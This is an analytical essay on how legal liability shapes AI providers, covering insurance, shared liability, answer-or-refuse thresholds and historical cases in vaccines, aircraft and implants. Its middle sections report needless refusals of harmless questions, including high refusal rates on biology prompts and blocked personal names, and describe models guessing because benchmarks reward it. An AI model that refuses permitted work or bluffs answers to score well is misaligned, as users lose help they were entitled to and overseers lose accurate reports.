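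Suppose each release of a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $5 million, but the $800 billion developer would expect to pay only $800,000 of it. Suppose also that near misses are a thousand times as likely, so each release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one. In a typical near miss, an AI agent breaks into a power company's network but does only $10 million of damage. To make up the remaining $4.2 million of expected harm, courts would have to award $4.2 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, which the developer could pay.

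That sum is 420 times the damage, far outside what American courts now allow. The Supreme Court lets courts consider potential harm to the person suing, but most of the potential victims here are other people. The sum is also extremely sensitive to the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. If that chance is one in ten million instead of one in a million, the right award is $420 million, and a jury would have no accident record to help it choose between the two.

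A developer could also stop the near misses without making the catastrophe less likely. In the example, halving the number of break-ins would save it $2.1 million per release, whatever happened to the larger risk. Weil accepts this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online summary of the proposal, and replies that the damages formula should give heavy weight to how strongly the two risks are correlated. Punitive damages would apply only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the small harm would also reduce the large one. This condition is sensible, but it gives the court another quantity to estimate.

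Some catastrophes may come without any near misses, and Weil concedes that the mechanism can't deter those. Liability also gives a company little reason to fund safety research that its rivals can copy, so Weil would support such research with prizes and subsidies. Other legal scholars, including Ramakrishnan, see tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until administrative regulation arrives, a view Weil rejects. At Harvard in February 2026, Weil was still presenting the framework, together with a requirement that developers carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous.

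### Shared liability among frontier developers

Another way around the insolvency limit is to make other companies pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), published by the legal outlet Lawfare, proposes that a developer that causes a catastrophe should pay what it can and the rest of the frontier industry should cover the remainder. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model parameter counts and AI revenue.

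If there were five developers worth $800 billion each, victims of the $5 trillion disaster could recover up to 80% of their losses instead of 16%. The developer at fault would still lose no more than $800 billion, so the scheme doesn't directly give it any new reason to be careful. The extra caution has to come from its four competitors, which would now have a reason to watch it. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices, outside audits and sharing tools that detect dangerous behavior in AI systems. The law could exempt these agreements from antitrust rules.

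Friedman considers the objection that companies will take more risks if their rivals share the cost. The simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the developer at fault has exhausted its own funds. The state funds that protect customers of failed insurers work this way. But exhausting the developer's funds would destroy a company that might be close to a safety breakthrough, or pass its staff and technology to a less scrupulous owner. Friedman therefore also considers having rivals pay earlier, through loans that the company must pay back.

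Competitors probably could not supervise each other well enough. They keep their unreleased models secret, and a careful developer that spotted a reckless rival would have no power to stop it. Friedman criticizes conventional regulation because a rule based on parameter counts may miss new designs that are dangerous at a smaller scale, but a formula that uses parameter counts to divide the bill has the same weakness. In the five-company example, a single disaster bankrupts the whole industry, so people would lose the services of the careful providers, which did nothing to cause it, along with those of the careless one.

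### When insurance makes providers more careful

Insurance turns a rare, large loss into a regular premium. Suppose a small developer has $2 billion in assets and a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. Without insurance, it can lose only its assets, so its expected loss is $2 million a year. An insurer that covers the full harm has to charge at least $20 million a year. If the developer halves the risk and the insurer notices, the premium can fall by $10 million, ten times what the developer would have saved without insurance.

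The developer won't buy this policy voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses that victims otherwise bear. Shavell makes the same point about the injurer with $30,000, where the share is seven-tenths. So the law has to require the insurance, as it does for nuclear operators.

*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their clients are, and to weaken it when they can't. A developer that pays the same premium however it behaves has less to lose from an accident than one with no insurance. The requirement may also keep companies with few assets out of the market, including some whose services would be worth having.

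Trout collects evidence of both effects. American drivers who let insurers monitor them for a possible discount became 30% safer, and car insurers developed crash ratings long before the federal safety agency did. But insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have mostly taught them how to avoid being sued, and cyber insurers have helped clients hire lawyers who hide damaging information. An insurer profits from fewer claims whether there is less harm or victims find it harder to prove. Trout argues that clear, strict liability makes such legal tactics less attractive. That counts in favor of strict liability, though negligence has an advantage when a company can't pay.

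Insurers put the most effort into safety when they cover a few large clients for very large losses, and when they specialize in one industry or are owned by their clients. Pollution insurance fits this pattern. In the studies Trout cites, it appears to reduce catastrophic risks such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but it has sometimes made small, frequent pollution worse.

Hallucinations are mostly small and frequent, so insurance is a poor tool for reducing them. Trout expects competition to do more, because a company that solved the problem would win customers. But customers would need to know which model makes fewer errors, which users of the travel assistant couldn't tell.

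For catastrophes, Trout recommends requiring a handful of frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover, and forbidding them to buy it from their own subsidiaries. Based on conversations with insurers, cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6–10% of the policy limit, compared with 0.3–3% for typical technology liability policies. Insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million, so the developers would have to form an insurer of their own, or the government would have to compel existing insurers to offer cover jointly. The hardest part is setting the premium. Trout finds that insurers can price uncertain risks they have already identified, but have been badly unprepared for risks they had not thought of, such as large terrorist attacks before 2001.

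### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Insurers have been moving away from this role. Late in 2025, according to Trout, brokers still expected ordinary business policies to cover most AI harms seen so far, including hallucinations, although few policies mentioned AI. Since January 1, 2026, American insurers have been able to use new standard clauses to exclude generative AI harms from commercial general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage. The insurer W.R. Berkley's own, broader clause removes all AI-related claims from professional and management policies.

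Bauer reports that by spring 2026, insurers including Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and Cincinnati Financial had filed to use the standard clauses or similar wording, and state regulators had approved most of the filings. Each insurer still decides whether to add the exclusion to a particular policy, so the filings don't show how many companies have lost cover.

A market for dedicated AI liability insurance is also forming, with programs at Lloyd's of London and the reinsurer Munich Re. Bauer put the available cover at roughly $10 million to $25 million per risk as of August 2026. That would pay for several awards of $1 million, but it is about a hundredth of the cover Trout wants frontier developers to carry. Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because they normally count on their clients' losses being largely independent, and when thousands of businesses rely on the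 same model, one fault can produce claims from all of them at once.

### Contractual promises

The three limits on contractual promises in *Three Ceilings*, a working paper by Bauer, who founded and runs a compliance consultancy, combine into one condition:

loss / chance of proving a failure ≤ the smaller of what the firm can pay and what a court will enforce

The left side is the smallest promise that compensates the client on average. This is the same multiplier as before, although Bauer bases it on compensation instead of deterrence.

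One case in the paper is a large legal matter worth 10 million in which the client could prove 80% of failures, so the law firm must promise damages of at least 12.5 million. A firm with 20 million of insurance can make that promise under English law if, as Bauer assumes, courts enforce sums up to about three times the loss. American courts enforce only sums close to the loss, so the promise fails there even with insurance. Without insurance, the firm has only 3 million of its own, and the promise fails in both countries. If the client checks the work with the same AI model that produced it, and shared blind spots cut the provable share to 61%, the promised damages must be about 16.4 million.

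Bauer's calibration covers twenty-four cases across the United States, England, Germany and Austria, each with two upper limits on damages, one set by law and the other by the firm's ability to pay. The firm's ability to pay is the tighter limit in three cases with insurance and in eleven after the exclusions. More insurance would raise the sum a firm can promise in the eight cases that switched, but not in the thirteen where the legal limit is still tighter.

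These results come from a calibrated model rather than observed contracts. Bauer assumes that every affected policy carries an exclusion and that a firm's own capital is 15% of its insured capacity. With shares from 5% to 25%, the number of solvency-limited cases ranges from ten to eighteen, so the direction of the shift is more reliable than its size. Bauer says the shift mainly affects civil-law countries such as Germany, but four of the eight cases that moved are English or American. The model also removes firms' professional indemnity insurance, whereas the standard clauses of January 2026 apply to general liability policies. The results therefore depend on how widely insurers adopt clauses like Berkley's.

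Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that the exclusions could also reduce the sums courts will enforce. English courts can uphold a promise to pay well above the client's loss if it protects a legitimate interest, which here would be keeping skilled people available to step in when the AI fails. If firms without insurance can't make credible promises, clients can't tell which firms have kept those skills, so they stop paying for them, and the courts then have no such interest to protect. In the model, if insurance is withdrawn deeply enough and for long enough, the legal limit stays low even after cover returns. Bauer knows of no court that has recognized this interest, so the argument is a prediction about what would follow if one did.

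## How providers respond short of closing a service

The travel assistant's provider could only answer every question or close. Real providers can also withdraw part of the service, warn people not to rely on the answers, or write contracts that make someone else pay. Outsiders may not notice a partial withdrawal, because the service still looks open.

### When to answer and when to refuse

Suppose a provider gains b from a right answer, loses L from a wrong one and gets nothing from a refusal. If q is the model's confidence, meaning the probability that its answer is right, then answering is worth on average

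q·b − (1 − q)·L

and the provider should answer only when

q > L / (b + L)

When b and L are both $1, the model answers only if its confidence is above 50%. With b unchanged, the threshold rises to 90% when L is $9 and to 99% when L is $99. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits this kind of rule to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970.

The confidence threshold for answering becomes extremely high when answers earn little. The travel assistant earns less than half a cent per answer, so at an L of $30 it should answer only when the answer is more than 99.985% likely to be right. Without mitigation, its answers are right 99.8% of the time, which isn't nearly enough.

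The rule leaves out the benefit to users. Suppose a right answer is worth $10 to everyone combined, of which the provider collects $1, and a wrong answer does $9 of harm, all of which the provider pays for. The provider will refuse whenever its confidence is below 90%, although answering does more good than harm on average whenever its confidence is above about 47%. Reducing L, the amount the provider pays for a wrong answer, to 90 cents would lower its threshold to about 47%, but would also give it much less reason to reduce errors.

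### How a whole subject can close

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions about drug interactions, the model's confidence is 95% for 900 answers and 99.5% for the other 100. With b still at $1 and L at $9, the provider answers them all and expects to gain $545. If L rises to $99, only the 100 higher-confidence answers pass the threshold, and the expected gain falls to $50. If identifying those 100 questions costs more than $50, the provider does better to block the subject, even though the model gets more than 95% of the questions right.

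Blocking a subject also takes little effort, since a crude filter can recognize a question about drugs much more easily than it can judge whether the answer is right. Users who are refused nine times out of ten will probably stop asking anyway.

### Why models guess

Most models behave as if L were close to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, attributes this to the tests that developers use to compare models. An ordinary test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Because the penalty is zero, the threshold is zero too, and a model that guesses a stranger's birthday scores better on average than one that says "I don't know". Of ten popular tests the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only a little.

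Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence target, t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. This is the answering rule with b at one point, solved for L. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, a target of 75% gives 3 and a target of 90% gives 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% target, which is a slip.)

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most questions, and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. A test that gives one point per correct answer and doesn't penalize errors ranks o4-mini first. Deducting more than about 0.08 points per error would reverse the order, so even a small penalty can change which model a provider should prefer.

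### What models do when errors have a price

A provider can't rely on a model to refuse the right questions just because it has been told the penalty for a wrong answer. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave four frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) questions that stated this penalty. The models mostly refused more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had refused every question.

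The researchers had each model answer twice, compare its two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. With a stated penalty of 1, this check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. On the ordinary test, which stated no penalty, it cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%. A company that sells its model on accuracy scores therefore has a reason to leave out such a check, which also adds the cost of the extra answers.

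Moon tested twelve versions of four small open models in November 2026 and found that how often they abstained depended on the wording of the instructions and hardly at all on the stakes. Adding one line, which told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. These models are far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, but they show how a provider that wants a few more refusals could end up with a model that refuses nearly everything.

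Moon also tried setting the threshold outside the model, using a separate estimate of whether each answer was right. This worked at some thresholds when the estimate had been tuned on similar questions. When it was tuned on one set of trivia questions and used on another, the method did worse at a 75% threshold than the crude instruction. General-purpose providers routinely face this problem because their users ask about many different subjects.

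A model's default threshold for answering may be quite low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that the open model Gemma 27B abstains more than half the time only when its confidence is below about 39%. Under the answering rule, that threshold would suit a provider that loses 63 cents from a wrong answer for every dollar it gains from a right one.

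Some tests now penalize errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one and does not penalize refusals, so answering improves a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In standings from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 out of 100. The tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, but that rate is the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it refused. A model that knows little can do very well on this measure by refusing often, so a court or regulator that considered only hallucination rates would reward refusal.

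### How often models refuse needlessly

The rate of needless refusal varies widely by subject. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages and found almost no refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google harmless prompts that look dangerous. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes harmless prompts about biological research.

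| Harmless questions | Models | Share refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | *HealMed* |
| Medical questions | GPT-5.4 | 0.06% | *HealMed* |
| Dangerous-looking prompts, older set | Six models | 0.4–2.8% | Jordan |
| Dangerous-looking prompts, harder set | Six models | 15.2–45.2% | Jordan |
| Biological research | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.7% | *RefusalBench* |
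| Biological research | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | *RefusalBench* |

The biology figures come from only twelve prompts, repeated five times each, but they illustrate how a provider can nearly close off a subject. Rival models such as Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused almost nothing in the same test, even when the prompts were more dangerous, so the refusals reflect a company's choice more than a technical necessity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in one outside evaluation. In another, Fable 5 declined roughly 8% of tasks and an older Claude model took over, so users could still get an answer, but from a weaker model.

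These refusals follow from Anthropic's policies against misuse, and nothing links them to damages claims. They also do not mean that refusals are rising everywhere, since Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model.

Medicine is better evidence of how liability affects providers, because wrong medical answers can do great harm and have led to lawsuits. Yet the models in *HealMed* answered almost every question. Either providers expect to pay little for these errors, or they gain enough from answering to accept the cost.

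### Blocking people's names

One refusal is clearly linked to a threatened lawsuit. In 2023 ChatGPT's answers described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as guilty in a bribery case. Lawyers quoted by Fortune (2023) said Hood had alerted the authorities to the bribes and was never charged. Hood threatened to sue for defamation, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI eventually added a filter for his name. ChatGPT then stopped with an error message instead of producing his full name.

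A December 2024 Ars Technica article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, lists four more names that had the same effect: Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The reasons for these blocks are less clear. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor. He says he never threatened to sue. Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert, had explained publicly how to request the deletion of personal data, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI responded to such a request by blocking his name. Nobody has explained the block on Faber. According to Deccan Herald, OpenAI told reporters that it sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy, and that a tool had flagged another name, David Mayer, by mistake.

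The answering rule explains why a provider might block a name completely. Few people ask about any one mayor, so b is tiny, while a second false accusation after a formal complaint could be very expensive. Blocking the name most hurts people who share it or who want accurate information about the mayor.

The programmer Willison (2024) noted that the block affected only OpenAI's consumer apps and not the API, which other companies use to build products on the same models. The block did not make the model more accurate, so it could still have produced the same false story about Hood in another company's product.

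### Restricting users and subjects

Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for people under 18. Minors could still use other features, and adults kept their access. Liability may have influenced the decision, because bereaved families had sued the company over teenagers' deaths. It isn't possible to tell how much the lawsuits contributed, because Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators, and US senators had introduced a bill the day before to ban AI companions for minors.

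Publicity alone can lead a provider to restrict access to a model. In November 2025 Google removed its open model Gemma from AI Studio, a website for developers, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google said it had never intended Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions, and it kept the model available to developers by other means.

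Companies' written rules don't reliably show what their models refuse. In October 2025 OpenAI revised its usage policies, which forbid tailored medical or legal advice unless a licensed professional is involved. Some news outlets reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering such questions, but OpenAI denied that ChatGPT's behavior had changed. The later GPT-5.4's low refusal rate in *HealMed* and the launch of Health in ChatGPT in July 2026 are both consistent with that denial. Such a rule may do more to help the company defend itself in court, where it can show that the user broke the rule, than to reduce the number of medical answers.

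### Warnings, contract terms and promises to pay

A provider can also try to reduce L without refusing any questions, by warning users to check its answers or stating in its terms that it isn't responsible for them. OpenAI's consumer terms have capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid over the previous year, whichever is greater. If terms like these reduce L from $9 to $4, the answering threshold falls from 90% to 80%. The provider then answers more questions and gets more of them wrong.

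A warning reduces harm if it persuades people to check an answer, but if they ignore it, it only shifts the loss from the provider to the user. Courts also limit how far a company can disclaim responsibility for what its chatbot says. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements about a refund, but PYMNTS reports that a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

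Some providers have instead accepted liability to win customers. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any resulting damages. OpenAI made a similar promise to business customers two months later. Microsoft's promise applied only to customers who left its content filters on, which gave them a reason to help prevent infringement.

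These indemnities show that a higher liability cost need not make a provider withdraw a service if accepting that cost also increases revenue. In the answering rule, the promise raises both L and b. Business customers with lawyers understood the copyright risk and could buy from another provider. Someone asking a free chatbot about chest pain has no such bargaining power, and the copyright promises do not cover false medical advice.

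### The incentive to say nothing

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) argue that if a company can't know in advance what its model will say about someone, defamation liability may encourage systems "that only say positive things about people" or that don't discuss people at all. Students could lose a tutor that explains uncomfortable history, and a parent might not learn that a teacher is a known sexual predator.

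The answering rule shows why this could happen. People rarely sue over false praise, so L is close to zero for a compliment, and the provider can allow one on very little evidence. A false accusation may cost the provider a great deal. Even a true one can bring a lawsuit that costs money to win, so the provider may prefer silence even at 100% confidence that the accusation is true. The name blocks are consistent with the prediction of silence, but there seems to be no documented case of a provider making its model flatter people for legal reasons.

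Henderson and colleagues also expect that if liability depends on what a company knew, the company will have a reason not to investigate its model's outputs. Correcting false statements by hand could even count against it as proof that it knew about them. Under negligence, a company might spend its money on standard warnings instead of accuracy, then argue that no reasonable person would have relied on the answer. They conclude that companies should face some liability, but not strict liability, which they think could shut down a promising industry.

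However, refusal is sometimes the right precaution. Kalai and colleagues show that even a model trained on error-free text will get some facts wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, it should initially get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. More training of the same kind won't supply the missing facts. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

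Whether a chatbot should guess also depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Making up what an acronym stands for does little damage, but a chatbot shouldn't guess the weight limit of an elevator. Refusing can also help the user more than a plausible guess would, as when a chatbot declines to diagnose a dangerous symptom and sends the user to an emergency room.

Liability does not separate these refusals from needless ones, because a person harmed after getting no answer will rarely have a claim against the provider. Being liable for wrong answers but rarely for refusals gives providers a reason to refuse too often, much as it encourages doctors to practice defensive medicine. A regulator could partly correct this by measuring both errors and refusals of harmless questions, as some of the tests above already do.

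### Has any provider left a market over damages?

There is no public record of a major AI provider leaving a market because of damages claims alone. The clearest national withdrawal came in spring 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month, but this followed an order from the Italian data-protection authority. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation.

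This is only weak evidence that providers could bear much higher damages. Few claims over false or harmful answers have led to large awards, so liability costs may have been too low so far to show how much providers can bear. Products that companies never launched are also rarely documented, and small firms can close without anyone recording why.

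## Vaccines, light aircraft and medical implants: did liability drive suppliers out?

Three American industries offer better evidence than AI does on whether high liability makes companies leave a market. Makers of childhood vaccines, small aircraft and the raw materials for medical implants faced waves of lawsuits between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. Many stopped supplying these products, and Congress then limited the claims, so each industry shows how suppliers responded when liability rose and when it fell.

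### Vaccines

DTP is a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). In the late 1970s and early 1980s, sensationalized television programs about children allegedly injured by the vaccine alarmed many parents, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026). *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports that the three DTP makers faced 4 lawsuits in 1980 and 73 in 1984. Sonoran News, a local news site, reports more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s.

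In 1984 families claimed $1.3 billion from makers of the DTP vaccine, more than 20 times the value of all DTP sales at $2.80 a dose, according to figures in Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019). If the makers had expected to pay even a twentieth of that, the payments would have used up all their revenue from the vaccine. The sums claimed are a poor guide to what defendants pay, and Shot of Prevention's *How the Fall of Vaccine Manufacturers Could Impact Public Health* reports that the makers won the great majority of their cases but spent millions of dollars on legal fees. They also had trouble buying liability insurance, according to North Dakota State University's *The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (NVICP) and Vaccine Manufacturer Liability* (2025).

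By 1986, according to Kim and colleagues, only two companies still made the DTP vaccine for the American market, and only one each made the polio vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The North Dakota handout, however, lists only one maker of pertussis vaccine at the end of 1985. Lederle Laboratories kept making DTP, but its price reached $11.40 a dose in 1986, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. That was about four times the market price two years earlier.

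Vaccine makers had reasons to leave besides lawsuits. Profit margins were low, production costs were rising, and the market was small compared with that for drugs. Shot of Prevention, which campaigns for vaccination, says the number of vaccine makers fell from 26 in 1967 to 3 in 1986, so the decline may have started well before the DTP lawsuits. Still, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government, found that uncertainty about liability was deterring production. Most likely, the lawsuits led companies to give up a business that was already barely worth staying in. This fits the travel assistant example, in which a smaller margin lowers the liability cost that a provider can bear. A supplier whose customers will pay four times as much can afford to stay, as Lederle did.

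The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 moved most claims to a no-fault fund, an arrangement some people have since proposed for AI. Families petition a federal court and don't have to show that anyone was careless. An official table lists injuries and how soon after the dose each must appear. If an injury fits the table, the court usually presumes the vaccine caused it. A tax on each dose pays for the awards.

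Lederle later cut its price four times, to $5.41. With the $4.56 tax, the total was $9.97, 13% less than in 1986. The company, which had an interest in defending the fund, attributed every cut to the fall in lawsuits and warned that the old problems would return if the fund failed.

Kim and colleagues tested the Act's effect on supply by comparing four vaccines it covered with others it did not, from 1980 to 1995. Output of the covered vaccines rose by about 4 million doses a year relative to the others, though the increase was statistically significant only from the third year. They found no significant effect on prices or the number of clinical trials. Over the same period, Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, began paying for hepatitis B and flu vaccines. This raised output by up to 20 million doses a year and led to about three more clinical trials. Four vaccines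 are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that subsidizing demand does more for a useful product than protecting its makers from lawsuits.

The results for victims are mixed. By August 2026 the fund had approved 13,310 petitions and dismissed 13,360, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal agency that helps run it. It approved 1,274 of 3,986 DTP petitions, or about a third. Successful petitioners have received about $378,000 on average, and the fund also pays most petitioners' legal fees, even when they lose. The law limits compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000 (HRSA, 2025). Cases take two to three years on average, partly because the law allows only eight officials to decide them. The fund has plenty of money, with $4.66 billion in September 2025.

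The Act also changed the makers' incentives. From 1988 to 1992, the tax was $4.56 on a dose of DTP but six cents on DT, which lacks the pertussis component. That gave buyers a reason to prefer the less risky product, but a company that made its DTP safer still paid $4.56. The tax is now 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents, regardless of the vaccine's risk.

In 2011 the Supreme Court removed another source of pressure on manufacturers by ruling that the Act bars lawsuits over a vaccine's design (ABA Journal, *Vaccine Design Defect Claims in State Courts Are Pre-Empted by Federal Law*). The parents of Hannah Bruesewitz, who had seizures after a DTP dose in 1992, had sued its maker, Wyeth. Their lawyer told the court in 2010 that scientists had discovered a safer way to design the pertussis component some 30 years before that dose. Despite this bar on design lawsuits, American doctors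 now use DTaP, a newer version that causes less pain and fever. HRSA's count of doses distributed from 2006 to 2024 includes about 130 million of DTaP on its own and none of the old DTP. The safer vaccine arrived without the threat of damages, though it might have arrived sooner with that threat.

### Light aircraft

General aviation covers all civil flying outside the commercial airlines, from corporate jets to hobbyists' propeller planes. American makers shipped 18,000 of these aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. In 1986 Cessna stopped making piston aircraft, the type most private pilots fly. It blamed liability costs, turned to business jets and larger propeller aircraft, and promised to resume piston production if Congress changed the law, according to the encyclopedia article *General Aviation Revitalization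 Act*.

The light aircraft industry's spending on claims and legal defense grew from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. In 1987 Beech, Cessna and Piper, the three main makers of single-engine piston aircraft, put their annual liability costs at $70,000 to $100,000 for each aircraft they built. The average new single-engine piston plane cost only about $112,000 in 1990.

The cost per aircraft makes liability look like a more decisive reason to stop production than it probably was. Accident victims could sue over any plane a company had ever built, and thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. The makers were dividing the cost of claims on their huge existing fleet by a very small number of new planes. Closing a production line avoids only the claims that new planes would have caused, which probably came to much less than $70,000 per plane.

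Sales could also have fallen for many other reasons. The United States had recessions in 1980, 1981–82 and 1990–91. Fuel and maintenance became more expensive, and Congress repealed a tax credit that had helped businesses buy aircraft. Makers had sold thousands of planes a year during the 1970s, and since a plane can last 30 years or more, buyers could choose from a large stock of cheaper used ones. The six experts GAO consulted gave the most weight to the price of new aircraft, which included the makers' liability costs.

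*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) attributes a 90% fall in sales to rising liability expenses. Liability probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because much else was happening in the same years.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Cessna reopened its piston production lines in 1996. According to AOPA's *Pilot Briefing* (2002), total aircraft shipments reached 2,816 in 2000, three times the 1994 figure but less than a sixth of the 1978 figure, then fell to 2,634 in 2001.

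Cessna's return is the best evidence that liability had kept it out, because the company had said beforehand what it would take for it to return. GAO's experts also rated the Act as the most important cause of the recovery in manufacturing. But the economy was also strong, and new schemes for sharing ownership of business aircraft had increased demand. The average price of a new piston aircraft still rose from $162,000 in 1994 to $220,000 in 1999, a 25% increase after inflation. Manufacturers attributed this partly to better technology.

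Liability may still have mattered despite the weak recovery, because the Act left makers liable for a new plane's first 18 years. It immediately removed most of the liability for the old fleet, but that should have had little effect on whether a new plane was worth building, unless claims over old planes had made it hard for companies to raise money or buy insurance.

Falling sales also left pilots flying older planes, which Nelson and Drews estimate raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices led more people to buy home-built planes, which have more accidents. From 1989 to 1992, Americans registered more new single-engine planes built from kits than built in traditional factories. Liability was supposed to make flying safer, but it led some pilots to choose more dangerous aircraft. Users of the travel assistant might likewise move to a rival that can't be held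 liable.

The reform seems to have made pilots more careful. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used the 18-year limit as a natural experiment, since an owner loses the right to sue the maker when a plane turns 18, but the plane's design stays the same. It compared older planes with younger ones before and after 1994, then looked separately at planes that reached the limit in later years. Both methods showed a fall of about 11% in the chance of an accident. The fall is 13.6% in the published version, as Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners retired more planes, flew much less at night and took more precautions, such as wearing seat belts and filing flight plans.

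This is good evidence for Shavell's point that victims who can recover their losses have less reason to take care. It doesn't show what happened to the design of new planes, because the makers had designed the planes in the study decades earlier. Pilots also have training and risk their own lives. Chatbot users who lost the right to sue might check answers a little more often, but many couldn't recognize a wrong one.

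### Medical implants

The first companies to leave the medical implant market were suppliers that earned almost nothing from it. Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints until surgeons found that its implants were breaking apart and damaging bone. It filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant.

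*When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or about $61,000 per lawsuit. At five cents of revenue per implant, DuPont would have had to supply 800 million implants to take in that much. A liability cost based only on trial awards would have been zero, missing the whole expense.

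DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants but kept supplying its other customers. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning also stopped in 1992, after a similar wave of lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the rest demanded that implant makers promise to cover any claims and prove they had enough insurance to do so.

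Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawals with a simple model. A supplier sells the same material in a large safe market and a small risky one. In the risky market, customers value a unit at anything from 0 to 1, after their own development costs, and each unit sold brings the supplier an expected liability of l. The most profitable price is

(1 + l) / 2

and the supplier's profit from the risky market is

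(1 − l)² / 4

Without liability, the price is 0.50 and half of the potential customers buy. If l is 0.50, the price rises to 0.75, only a quarter buy, and the supplier's profit falls by three-quarters. Once l reaches 1, expected claims per sale equal the most any customer would pay, so the supplier leaves the risky market and keeps all its profit from the safe one.

To measure the effect on innovation, the economists counted 46,645 applications for US medical device patents from 1985 to 1995. They compared narrow patent categories consisting mostly of implants with other medical device categories. They left out jaw and breast implants, where failures and lawsuits could have reduced innovation directly.

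After 1990, patenting in implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. Patenting in the two groups had moved together until then, and the gap widened as more suppliers left. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States. The number of implant operations did not fall noticeably, so weak demand is an unlikely explanation. The decline affected both large and small companies and included some of the most frequently cited inventions. The chemical companies that supplied the materials patented as many new polymers as before, so although the lawsuits hit these suppliers, innovation fell among their customers.

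Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1 billion a year. The figure is rough and doesn't fully include the harm some of those devices might have done. Patents are also an indirect measure, although applications to sell the highest-risk implants fell too.

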